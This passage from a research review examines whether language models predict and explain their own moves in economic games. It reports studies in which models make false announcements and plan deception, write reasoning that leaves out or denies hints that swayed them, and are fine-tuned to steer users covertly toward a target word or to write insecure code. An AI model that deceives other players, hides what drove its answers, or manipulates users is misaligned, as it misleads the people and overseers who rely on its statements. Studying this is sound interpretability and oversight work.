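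| GPT-5.2, % broken | 97 | 62 | 33 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, tokens given | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude, % broken | 100 | 17 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude, tokens given | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama, % broken | 89 | 87 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| Llama, tokens given | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

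GPT-5.2 and Claude both became much more honest, but in different ways. By round nine, GPT-5.2's players were truthfully announcing that they would give nothing. Claude's players promised contributions in round one but gave nothing. In round two they mostly admitted that they would give nothing, and then they gradually announced and made larger contributions. Llama's announcements stayed false while its contributions shrank. These percentages don't reflect how far a contribution was from what the player announced, so a player who announces 5 tokens and gives 4 counts the same as one who announces 5 and gives none.

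The rise in honesty probably came from the players learning to announce what they planned to contribute, rather than from better self-knowledge. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, over 90% of the broken announcements had already differed from the player's plan.

### Plans that depend on the other players

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, if at least one of the five players volunteers, each volunteer earns nothing and everyone else earns 1. If nobody volunteers, each player loses 5. In the first round, 98% of Llama's players announced that they would volunteer, but nobody volunteered in any of the 20 games.

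GPT-5.2's mismatches were different. Its plan and its move differed 46% of the time, so the plan predicted the move barely better than a coin toss. Much of this may be a sensible response to new information. A player could plan not to volunteer, hear that nobody else will, then announce that it will volunteer and do so. Under the classification, this counts as "intended deceptive", although the player has misled nobody. Another player could announce early that it won't volunteer, then volunteer when everyone else says they won't either. That counts as an impulsive broken announcement.

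The share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues interpret this as learning to free-ride, but the overall rate doesn't show whether players said they would volunteer and then didn't, or the reverse.

The planning prompt asked how the player would react to the others' announcements, but the comparison uses only the single intended move. If a player wrote "I won't volunteer unless nobody else does" and then volunteered because the others had all announced they wouldn't, it would seem to have abandoned its plan even though it had followed it. This matters less in the Diner's Dilemma, where the expensive dish earns a player more whatever the others order.

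### Whether the plan produces the move

The model receives its plan again as input when it announces a move and when it makes one, so it may simply be following what it wrote. Shi and colleagues point out that the plan is also model output and may not reflect the computation behind the move, so they call the premeditation self-reported.

A companion experiment without a planning stage gives some evidence that the Diner's Dilemma plans didn't cause the moves. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked for a move. GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish in every scenario, and Llama 3.3 70B ordered the cheap one in 83% to 90% of them, depending on group size. These models are older than the ones that wrote plans but showed the same tendencies, so GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick probably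 didn't need a written plan to play as they did.

The companion experiment is less useful as evidence about lying because the researchers wrote the models' announcements, using each possible one equally often. The main result was that models departed from these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But a model that ignored the announcement would depart from it in half the scenarios with two options and five-sixths of those with six. With three games of each kind, that averages 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. Most models' explanations also usually failed to acknowledge the broken promise, which is unsurprising if the models were ignoring announcements they hadn't written.

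The planning stage may have encouraged the lies, though not necessarily the moves. It has separate questions about what the player will do and what it will say, which suggests that the answers might differ. This could explain why Llama made false announcements that gained it nothing. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes both experiments, adds a simulation where agents could communicate freely and didn't have to announce anything. Planned deception there took the form of strategic silence, so the high rates of planned false announcements may depend on requiring an announcement every round.

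A direct test would have the model make its final choice again after the same announcements, under three conditions: with its own plan in the prompt, with no plan, and with a plan that calls for the opposite move. If GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in all three, its plan would be a forecast of what it was going to do anyway. If its order changed with the plan, writing the plan would be part of how it decides. An overseer could still use such a plan to predict the move, but the plan wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

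### Which comparison measures self-knowledge

The right test of a model's self-knowledge is to compare its plan with its move, provided that the model doesn't see the plan when it moves. Comparing the announcement with the move measures whether other players can rely on the announcement, and comparing the plan with the announcement shows whether the model announced what it intended to do.

The Diner's Dilemma is an easy test because GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every time. The Volunteer's Dilemma is harder to test. A fair version needs a plan with five answers, one for each number of other players who might announce that they will volunteer, and the researcher would score only the answer for the number who did.

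## Do a model's reasons for a move hold when the facts change?

A model's explanation for one move also implies how it would move in other situations. If it defected because the game was about to end, it should be more willing to cooperate when many rounds remain. A researcher can test the explanation by working out what it implies for an altered game, running that game in fresh conversations, and counting how often the model moves as implied. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it concerns what the model would have done if the facts had been different.

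The test is more demanding than self-prediction, because a model could correctly predict that it will defect and still give a reason that had nothing to do with the defection.

### A rejected offer

Suppose a model playing the ultimatum game rejects $20 out of $100 and says that the split was unfair. To test that reason, a researcher has to change the total as well as the offer. If the total stays at $100, a model that objects to unfair splits should accept $50 and reject $10, but so should a model that wants at least $25. If the total changes, the model that objects to unfair splits should accept $20 out of $40, which is an equal split, and reject $100 out of $500, which is as unequal as the original offer, while the model that wants at least $25 should do the opposite.

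The word "unfair" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the model getting much less than the other player, or to someone choosing to treat the model badly. A random draw can separate these meanings because it can produce the same split without anyone choosing it. The other player must still receive the remaining $80, or the draw would remove the inequality as well as the choice.

| Altered game | "The split is unequal" | "Someone chose to treat me badly" | "I want at least $25" |
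|---|---|---|---|
| A person offers $50 of $100 | accept | accept | accept |
| A person offers $10 of $100 | reject | reject | reject |
| A person offers $20 of $40 | accept | accept | reject |
| A person offers $100 of $500 | reject | reject | accept |
| A random draw gives $20 of $100 | reject | accept | reject |

If the model rejects the original offer in 90 runs out of 100 and the randomly generated one in 88, the inequality itself seems to matter. If it rejects the random offer in only 15, its objection was to the person's choice. If it usually rejects an equal split, $20 out of $40, neither kind of unfairness explains its behaviour. The researcher should ask the model what it means by "unfair" before running the altered games, because otherwise either result with the random offer could count as a success.

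Changing the facts also changes the prompt's wording, which can itself affect how a model plays. A control could change something irrelevant to the stated reason, such as the proposer's name. If that reduces rejections as much as the random draw does, the drop under the random draw is weak evidence that the model rejected offers because they were unfair.

A reason that fails the test may be incomplete rather than false. A model that rejects $20 out of $100 but accepts $100 out of $500 might reject splits because they are unfair, but only when less money is at stake. An explanation that mentions only unfairness leaves out that condition, and anyone who used it to predict the second decision would still have been wrong.

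### Results from ordinary questions

Researchers developed these tests on factual questions and similar tasks, not games. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with hints toward a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the hints shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning. Reasoning that leaves out the hint implies that the model would have given the same answer without it, so removing the hint tests the explanation. Later work found that some reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

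In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) derived the altered questions from the model's explanation. For example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, the researchers had language models write ten related questions. People then judged which answer the explanation implied, and the researchers dropped any question for which it implied none. The score, called simulation precision, is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as implied:

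precision = N(answer as implied) / N(explanation implies an answer)

In the ultimatum example, suppose the model's explanation for rejecting the offer is that the split was unequal. If its moves match that explanation in four of the five altered games, it scores 0.8. But someone who ignored the explanation and guessed that the model would reject every offer, as it had rejected the first, could expect to score 0.6 if the stated reason were true. A precision score therefore needs to be compared with the score for predictions made without the explanation.

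On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. Precision fell to 38% when a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, so the test detects bad explanations. People were worse at detecting them, because an explanation's precision was almost unrelated to how plausible they found it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A strong language model given the same task improved by about 15 percentage points, and a weaker one, which had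 more room to improve, by about 31.

If the human result carries over to games, people who read a model's reasons will feel much more confident that they know its next move, but they won't predict it much better. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and findings from a yes-or-no question about school lunches may not apply well to explanations of strategic choices.

Training can make explanations more informative, at least about hints. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, then rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer without the hint. A score that combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. On one dataset, the second model detected 87% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer,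 up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%.

One question asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut that the writer's husband had been saving. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no after the user had suggested that answer. Before training, its reasoning didn't mention being swayed by the user. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that it would have said yes and was adjusting its answer to the user's opinion.

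The gain was only about two points on more general altered questions, which are closer to the ultimatum variations. Training on hints did not help with these questions, and it barely helped when the hint argued *against* an answer. A model trained on hints might therefore report that the sentence "Play like a pro" had changed its move, yet be no better at explaining why it rejected an offer.

### Reasoning before the move and explanations after it

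A model's written reasons can affect its move only if it writes them before it chooses, so that they are in its context. An explanation that a researcher requests afterwards could still be a good guide to the model's other moves, if the model applies the same considerations when it explains as when it plays.

Neither reasoning written before an answer nor an explanation written after it has a clear advantage in predicting a model's other answers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's earlier reasoning scored 81.1% and its later explanations 83.9% on the yes-or-no questions, while the earlier reasoning scored slightly higher on a second task. Hong and Roth also found that the two helped about equally. Since an explanation written after the answer can't have produced it, a high score doesn't show that the earlier reasoning did. To test that, a researcher has to change the reasoning and keep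 the game the same, for instance by editing "the game will probably continue" to "the game will probably end" and letting the model finish from there.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) distinguished two ways a model's move could fail to match its written reasoning. The model might reach a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or it might state a decision and then do something else. Wang tested for both in Texas Hold'em poker with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

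The second kind of failure was rare. When the models stated their decision on a labelled line, they carried it out in 98.2% to 99.3% of cases. A cruder program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" had flagged Haiku as contradicting itself 26% of the time and Gemini 22%, but the reasoning often mentioned several possible actions and the program picked out the wrong one. Game studies that infer a model's intentions from free text could make the same mistake.

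To test the first step, Wang had the models write out a rule and their estimates of the hand's chance of winning and the pot odds. The pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in, divided by the pot after that payment. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying just enough to stay in.

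In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, and its stated reason was the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". Haiku misapplied the rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11%, compared with 3% for DeepSeek. Of Haiku's departures from the rule, 99.5% were cautious.

That figure is less striking than it looks. Folding and calling are both more cautious than raising, so when the rule requires a raise, any departure from it counts as cautious. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule required a raise. The prompt also supplied the rule, which ignores much of what poker players consider, so Haiku may have been repeating a rule it wasn't using. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the misapplication rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

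Haiku's comment about opponents may therefore explain its call better than the rule does. A counterfactual test could keep both estimates the same and leave only one opponent in the hand. If Haiku still called, the number of opponents wasn't the reason.

### Reasons about the length of a game

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* come close to a counterfactual test in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had the models write a short rationale before every move. Many of the almost 32,000 rationales cited the chance of future rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran separate tournaments with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of the match ending after each round. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated, as percentages.

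| Chance of ending | GPT-4o mini, all moves | GPT-4o mini, after mutual cooperation | Gemini 2.5 Flash, all moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6 | 99.2 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| 25% | 87.1 | 99.5 | 76.8 | 98.1 |
| 75% | 95.7 | 100 | 2.2 | 0 |

Gemini's reasons hold well when the facts change. With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns at least as much as defecting only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and Gemini stopped cooperating when that chance fell to 25%. In that tournament, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of its 148 sampled rationales.

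GPT-4o mini's reasons don't hold when the facts change. In one rationale, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then cooperated because this "could foster trust" in later rounds. If later rounds were the reason, it should have cooperated less when they were unlikely. Its overall cooperation rate rose instead, partly because short matches contain few betrayals to punish. Comparing only moves made after mutual cooperation avoids this problem, and in those moves the length of the match made practically no difference to how often it cooperated.

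Each condition had only one tournament, and the mix of opponents changed as successful players multiplied. Gemini also cooperated so rarely in the shortest matches that its last figure must come from very few moves. Still, the drop from 85% to 2% is too large to be easily explained by these problems.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model's rationales produce its moves. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o mini retaliated against 76% of defections when its rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and against none when it didn't. But a model already inclined to retaliate would also be more likely to write about its opponent, so the correlation doesn't show that the rationale caused the retaliation.

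A mistake by Gemini is more persuasive. In a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, it calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33 and gave that length as its reason for cooperating. It defected in almost every other case in that tournament, so the miscalculation probably changed its move. Correcting the number in the rationale and letting Gemini continue from there would test this directly.

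### Beliefs about the opponent

Models often justify a move by what the opponent is likely to do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about an opponent. In one experiment, three open models played repeated games with two actions, A and B, against opponents who chose between them with fixed probabilities. The researchers asked each model to estimate the opponent's probabilities. They also trained a simple statistical model to decode an estimate from the language model's internal activity just before it moved.

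The decoded estimates were more accurate than the reported ones in four of the five estimation tasks, which covered three kinds of game. In the two-action games, choosing the best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's play achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

Decoding an opponent's probabilities requires little more than a count of past moves, so the models may have recorded the moves without drawing conclusions from them. However, Sobotka and colleagues report the same pattern for the estimates the models stated in words. Even an honest answer to "What do you expect your opponent to do?" can therefore be a poor predictor of the model's move.

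Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was the best reply, they gave it a much lower probability. They still favored A after the researchers swapped the labels. If a model's stated reason for choosing A is its opponent's habits, swapping the labels is a simple counterfactual test of that reason, because the same reason now implies B.

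These models had to answer with only a letter, so they had no written reasoning to connect the estimate to the move. The gap was also smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### How a move changes during reasoning

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines what written reasoning adds. The researchers interrupted a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured its probability of defecting and its prediction of which of five strategies the opponent was following. They did this in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds.

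The model's reasoning clearly affected its moves. Against an opponent that always cooperated, its probability of choosing the best move, defection, rose from 27% before reasoning to 83% after. Against tit-for-tat, where the best move was cooperation, the probability of choosing it fell from 71% to 35%. After a run of mutual defections, the model often mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final guess about tit-for-tat was wrong, it had guessed correctly earlier and then changed its guess.

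A model's explanation can therefore be wrong about the game but still correctly state why the model made its move. For example, "I defected because my opponent always defects" is false if the opponent plays tit-for-tat, but the model may have defected because it believed this. The counterfactual test would be to show the model a history in which the opponent clearly reciprocates cooperation. If the model then cooperated, its explanation would pass the test, even though it was wrong about the opponent.

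The model's guess about the opponent usually settled before its move did. The guess settled at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent who always defected, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The probability of defecting settled only at about 98%. Small late changes could have delayed that point, so the model may have decided earlier. In one round against an opponent who always cooperated, for example, the probability of defecting jumped soon after the midpoint and stayed high.

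*Tracking Representations* used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 74% of rounds, terms such as "exploit" appeared in the translation but not in the model's written reasoning. For terms such as "punish", the figure was 71%.

 The presence of these terms doesn't establish that they influenced the move, because the researchers didn't remove them to see whether the move changed.

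The researchers could get some evidence by lowering the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to −5 and leaving the other payoffs alone. If the model then defected more often but its reasoning never mentioned the risk of exploitation, the reasoning would have left out something that affected the move.

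## Does it matter that nothing is at stake for the model?

A model gains and loses nothing when a payoff in its prompt drops from 0 to −5. Economists would normally distrust an experiment on people that had no real payoffs, because someone who says how they would split an imaginary $10 is only predicting how they would act with real money. For a model, both the question and the game are text and no money is involved, so it is unclear whether the distinction between predicting and acting applies.

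### Why economists pay their subjects

An experiment can test a theory about players who want more points only if its players do want more points. Economists give them a reason by exchanging the points for money. Payment also puts a price on generosity. In the dictator game, where one player simply decides how much to share, imaginary generosity costs nothing, so unpaid answers may overstate how much people care about others, as Fehr, Senn and colleagues (2024) warn in *Do monetary incentives matter for identifying social preferences?*

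Experimenters who rely on unpaid choices assume that people know how they would behave, as Gillis and Hettler (2007) point out in *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game and Andreoni's Public Goods Game*. Studies that ask models to predict their own behavior test the same assumption about models.

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much subjects could earn. The review counted results instead of pooling them, and its sample of studies wasn't random. The most common finding was that pay didn't change average performance. Pay improved performance on tasks where more effort helps, such as a memory test in which paid subjects recalled 12.0 items and unpaid subjects 9.8. It could also make performance worse. In one study, subjects predicted which students had won honours and could use a simple formula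 that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid subjects mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while paid subjects tended to abandon it and got 63%.

In bargaining games, paying subjects hardly changed the average results. Pay had more effect on choices that have no correct answer but can make a person look good. Players in dictator games usually kept substantially more when the money was real, and people choosing between gambles mostly took fewer risks. In a study of everyday products, 31% of people said they would buy, but only 9% did. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that unpaid subjects partly want to appear generous or bold, or to please the experimenter, and that these goals give way to earning money when subjects are paid.

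### Paid and unpaid play in three games

Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, recruited 756 people online and randomly assigned each to one of four games. Everyone received $0.40 for taking part. In half of the conditions, participants could also earn up to $1 depending on the result of the game, and in the other half they earned nothing more.

In the dictator game, unpaid dictators gave away 43.8% of the money and paid ones 33.2%. If the unpaid answers count as predictions, people overestimated their generosity by about 11 percentage points. However, according to Fehr and colleagues, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers on the game found no significant difference between real and imaginary money.

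In *How do monetary incentives affect the measurement of social preferences?* (2025), Fehr and colleagues ran a broader test on a sample resembling the American population. Participants chose how to divide money in 12 situations, some of which let them pay to make the other person poorer. One group's choices had no effect on anyone's earnings, while two other groups played for real money, with stakes five times higher in one than in the other. Neither paying people nor raising the stakes changed their choices much. But estimates of how strongly people cared about others were inflated and less precise when they were based on unpaid choices. Unpaid questions therefore seem good enough for sorting people into types, but not for measuring how generous they are.

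In the ultimatum game, Amir and colleagues found that proposers offered 46.1% without pay and 49.7% with it, a difference of borderline significance. Pay did not significantly change the lowest offer that responders would accept, but it reduced the number who gave inconsistent answers, such as accepting a low offer and rejecting a higher one. So without pay, a mismatch between what responders say and what they do may come from carelessness.

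Very large stakes can matter more. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* describes an experiment in India whose highest stakes exceeded an average year's income in the area. Offers and rejection rates both fell as the stakes rose, but proposers had also read that the lowest possible offer was the rational one.

In the public-goods game, Amir and colleagues found no significant effect of pay, and people contributed 67.7% of their money across the two conditions. With about 95 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Drouvelis, Ioannidis and Kallbekken report in *Monetary vs. hypothetical incentives* that pay changes behaviour in a standard public-goods game, but not in one where players can punish each other.

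Like most strategy-method experiments, these comparisons use different people for the two conditions, so they show only average errors. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that an experimental change may affect paid and unpaid subjects differently even when their average behaviour is the same. This matters for prediction because people might correctly say how much they would contribute in an ordinary public-goods game and still be wrong about how a new rule would affect them.

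People also misjudge their honesty when nothing is at stake. *Bringing it all back home* (Janas, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) asked 3,000 Americans to think of a number from 1 to 10, showed them a random one, and asked whether the two matched. Saying yes was worth an extra $10. If everyone had been honest, about 10% would have said yes. Among people told to treat imaginary money as real, 18.6% said yes, compared with 31.4% of those who had a chance of receiving real money.

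### What a model could have at stake

One view is that all of a model's play is hypothetical. Offering $40 and predicting an offer of $40 are then answers to the same kind of question, so a model's move and its prediction should agree unless the wording of the questions differs. Another view is that training has given models preferences, which can affect how they respond to the payoffs in a prompt even though nobody pays out. A model might then choose its move based on which outcome it prefers, but answer a question about the move in a way that makes it look good. A model may also play differently when it believes its move has real consequences.

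Grok 4 Fast overstated its altruism by 33 points, although it had nothing at stake in either its predictions or its choices. A lack of stakes is therefore not enough to make a model's predictions agree with its play. People in dictator games may overstate their generosity because giving costs them money, but that can't explain Grok's gap. This leaves only a weaker form of the first view, that any gap between a model's predictions and its play must come from something other than money.

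In some experiments, it is hard to tell whether a model is playing a game or predicting how one would go. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) studied ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in a trust game. A sender can pass points to a receiver, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many to return. In the one-shot version, each query had a chatbot play 30 games against itself. A chatbot that produces both players' moves in 30 games is arguably describing how such games go, so comparing its predictions with its "play" could mean comparing two descriptions.

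### The same game with larger numbers

If payoffs in a prompt engage a model's preferences, their size might affect how it plays. Han and colleagues tested this by multiplying every payoff in their ten-round prisoner's dilemma by a factor that ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In the standard version, the payoffs are penalties that players try to keep low. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Multiplying all of these by 1,000 doesn't change how attractive defection is relative to cooperation.

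The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across ten such scales. The last two columns show the effect, in percentage points, of telling a player to be cooperative instead of selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", scales up to 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", scales from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
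| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The scale of the penalties had a statistically significant effect on every model, but the direction varied. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at the standard scale. As the penalties grew, GPT also became more cooperative and then levelled off, Qwen became slightly less cooperative, and Claude's cooperation fell and then recovered. These results don't support, as a general rule, the researchers' earlier conclusion that higher stakes make models more cooperative. They had based it on an earlier version of the paper, which tested three older models at three scales and found that all of them cooperated more at the two larger scales than at the smallest.

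A preference for kindness could make a player sensitive to the scale of the penalties, but the player's behavior would normally change in the opposite direction from Grok's. Suppose cooperating gives a player satisfaction worth 3 penalty points, whatever the scale. Against a cooperator, defecting saves 2 points at the standard scale, so the player cooperates. At ten times the scale, defecting saves 20, so the player defects.

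Some people cooperate more when the stakes are lower. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) found this by having each participant face prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes. Most studies of stake size have found no strong effect, and Yamagishi and colleagues attribute their result to letting people compare several stakes. Han and colleagues' games each used a single payoff scale, so the models couldn't make that comparison.

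The effects of the instructions are even harder to explain as a response to stakes. Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative only at the larger scales. When every penalty was 1 or less, they cooperated more when told to be selfish. A player who cares about its penalties has no obvious reason to reverse the meaning of an instruction when the penalties are small. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers. Other possible explanations they mention are the parts of the prompt that don't change with the scale, differences in training, and a distorted imitation of how people respond to stakes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

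*Real incentives really matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) found that imaginary rewards increased people's effort only slightly, and far less than real rewards did, even when the imaginary amounts were hugely inflated. By contrast, changing imaginary amounts moved Grok's cooperation by 64 points. A model can react strongly to a number without valuing what it stands for, so this doesn't mean Grok took the larger amounts seriously.

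Han and colleagues measured how much the models cooperated, but didn't ask them to predict their moves. Their results show that if Grok correctly predicted its play with one set of penalties and then played with another, its prediction could be off by up to 64 points. Quoting the actual penalties in the question would remove this problem and test whether Grok predicts its own drop in cooperation when the penalties are tiny.

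The selfish and cooperative instructions would make an even better test. An outsider who knew only the instruction would expect "You are cooperative" to increase cooperation, and that prediction would be far off for Qwen.

### Consequences that the model takes to be real

Ou and colleagues also describe a trust-game study by Johnson and Obradovich (2024), which they say showed that "actual incentives" affected how much models trusted. This is closer to the economists' comparison than payoff scaling is, because it concerns whether an incentive is real, not how large it is. If a model's answer to a hypothetical game counts as a prediction of how it will play for real incentives, a difference between the two is a gap between prediction and play. A single average level of trust would not show whether there is such a gap.

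But a model learns about an "actual" incentive only by reading about it, whereas a person can spend the money later. Whether the researcher keeps a promise to pay doesn't affect the model's move, because the prompt is the same either way. An apparent response to real incentives could therefore be a response to the sentence announcing them. To rule out an effect of wording alone, a researcher would have to vary the phrasing that describes the consequences as real or imaginary.

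Players who are told that a game is hypothetical also may not believe it. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 people, found that many participants given standard hypothetical instructions still expected payment. The unpaid choices clustered around an equal split and varied less than the paid ones, although the researchers had expected real money to reduce the variation. Amir and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in their dictator game. If some "unpaid" participants expected money, the comparison understates the effect of pay. A comparison of a model's choices in real and hypothetical games would understate the effect of stakes in the same way if the model responded to the "real" game as if it might be a test.

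Real stakes would also affect a model differently from a person. When a person plays the dictator game for real money, giving costs them money. If a researcher promises to donate whatever a model gives away, the gift helps someone, but the model still has no use for the money it keeps. Real stakes could then make the model *more* generous, whereas self-interest makes people less generous. The experiment would therefore be little help in finding out whether the model overstates its generosity as people do.

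A better experiment could have the model play on behalf of a user, who keeps whatever the model doesn't give to a stranger. Half of the prompts would say that both people will receive the money, and the other half would say that the amounts are imaginary. The researchers would pay the money whenever a prompt promised it. In a separate question, they would quote each complete prompt and ask the model to predict its choice. These invented results, out of $10, show three possible outcomes.

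| | Gives, imaginary money | Gives, real money | Predicts, imaginary money | Predicts, real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality makes no difference | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Reality matters and the model foresees it | $5 | $3 | $5 | $3 |
| Reality matters and the model doesn't foresee it | $5 | $3 | $5 | $5 |

Only the last row has a gap between prediction and play, even though real money also lowers giving by $2 in the row above. The prediction question is hypothetical in every case, as it is for people, so a model could also make the last row's mistake by treating any question about a game as imaginary.

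The researchers could ask in further conversations whether the model believes the money will change hands. They should still compare all the runs under each prompt, not just those in which the model says it believes the promise. A model might express doubt mainly when it is already inclined to keep the money for the user, and leaving out those runs would make it look more generous than it is.

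## Can models describe dispositions that training gave them?

When a model says that it plays fair, the statement could come from text about AI assistants or from something particular to that model. Fine-tuning makes these two sources easier to separate because researchers choose the disposition. They might train a model on thousands of examples of choosing a gamble over a sure payment, none of which uses a word such as "risk", and then ask it in a new conversation how it makes decisions. They can also train a second copy to prefer the sure payment. Both copies started with the same knowledge of AI assistants, so if they give the same generic self-description, it is wrong for at least one of them.

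### Risky choices and a word game

Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this test in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), fine-tuning models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. The prompts contained no examples of the models' choices. Lindsey recounts that a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chose between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that another model, trained on insecure code, could state that its code was insecure.

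Betley and colleagues also used a game called Make Me Say. The model chats with someone who doesn't know about the game, and tries to get them to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying it first. It wins only if the other person can't guess the word afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned a model to play this way and then asked which word it wanted the user to say.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these tests on open models. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their training.

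| Trained disposition | Model | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% |

Some of these questions are easy to get right by luck. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" has two possible answers, and one question about the word game lists ten words. Another experiment provides a rough baseline. The researchers gave a model the internal changes produced by training on code and asked it about risk, then gave it the changes from training on risk and asked it about code. Only 10% to 22% of the answers matched the disposition in the question, so fine-tuning doesn't simply make models agree that they are reckless or careless.

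In the word game, the model might pick "ring" from a list even if it can't describe its own aim, because training it to steer conversations towards "ring" probably makes it more likely to produce that word in any context. A good control would be to ask which word another AI system is steering the user towards, since a model that still answers "ring" isn't describing itself.

Models do much worse when the question doesn't mention the trait. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models open questions, such as whether they had unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. Their Qwen3 models described the trained behaviour less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on many models whose behaviours they knew. With it attached, the 14-billion-parameter model described its trained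 behaviour 77% of the time, even for behaviours the adapter wasn't trained on. The models' weights therefore already contained information about the behaviours.

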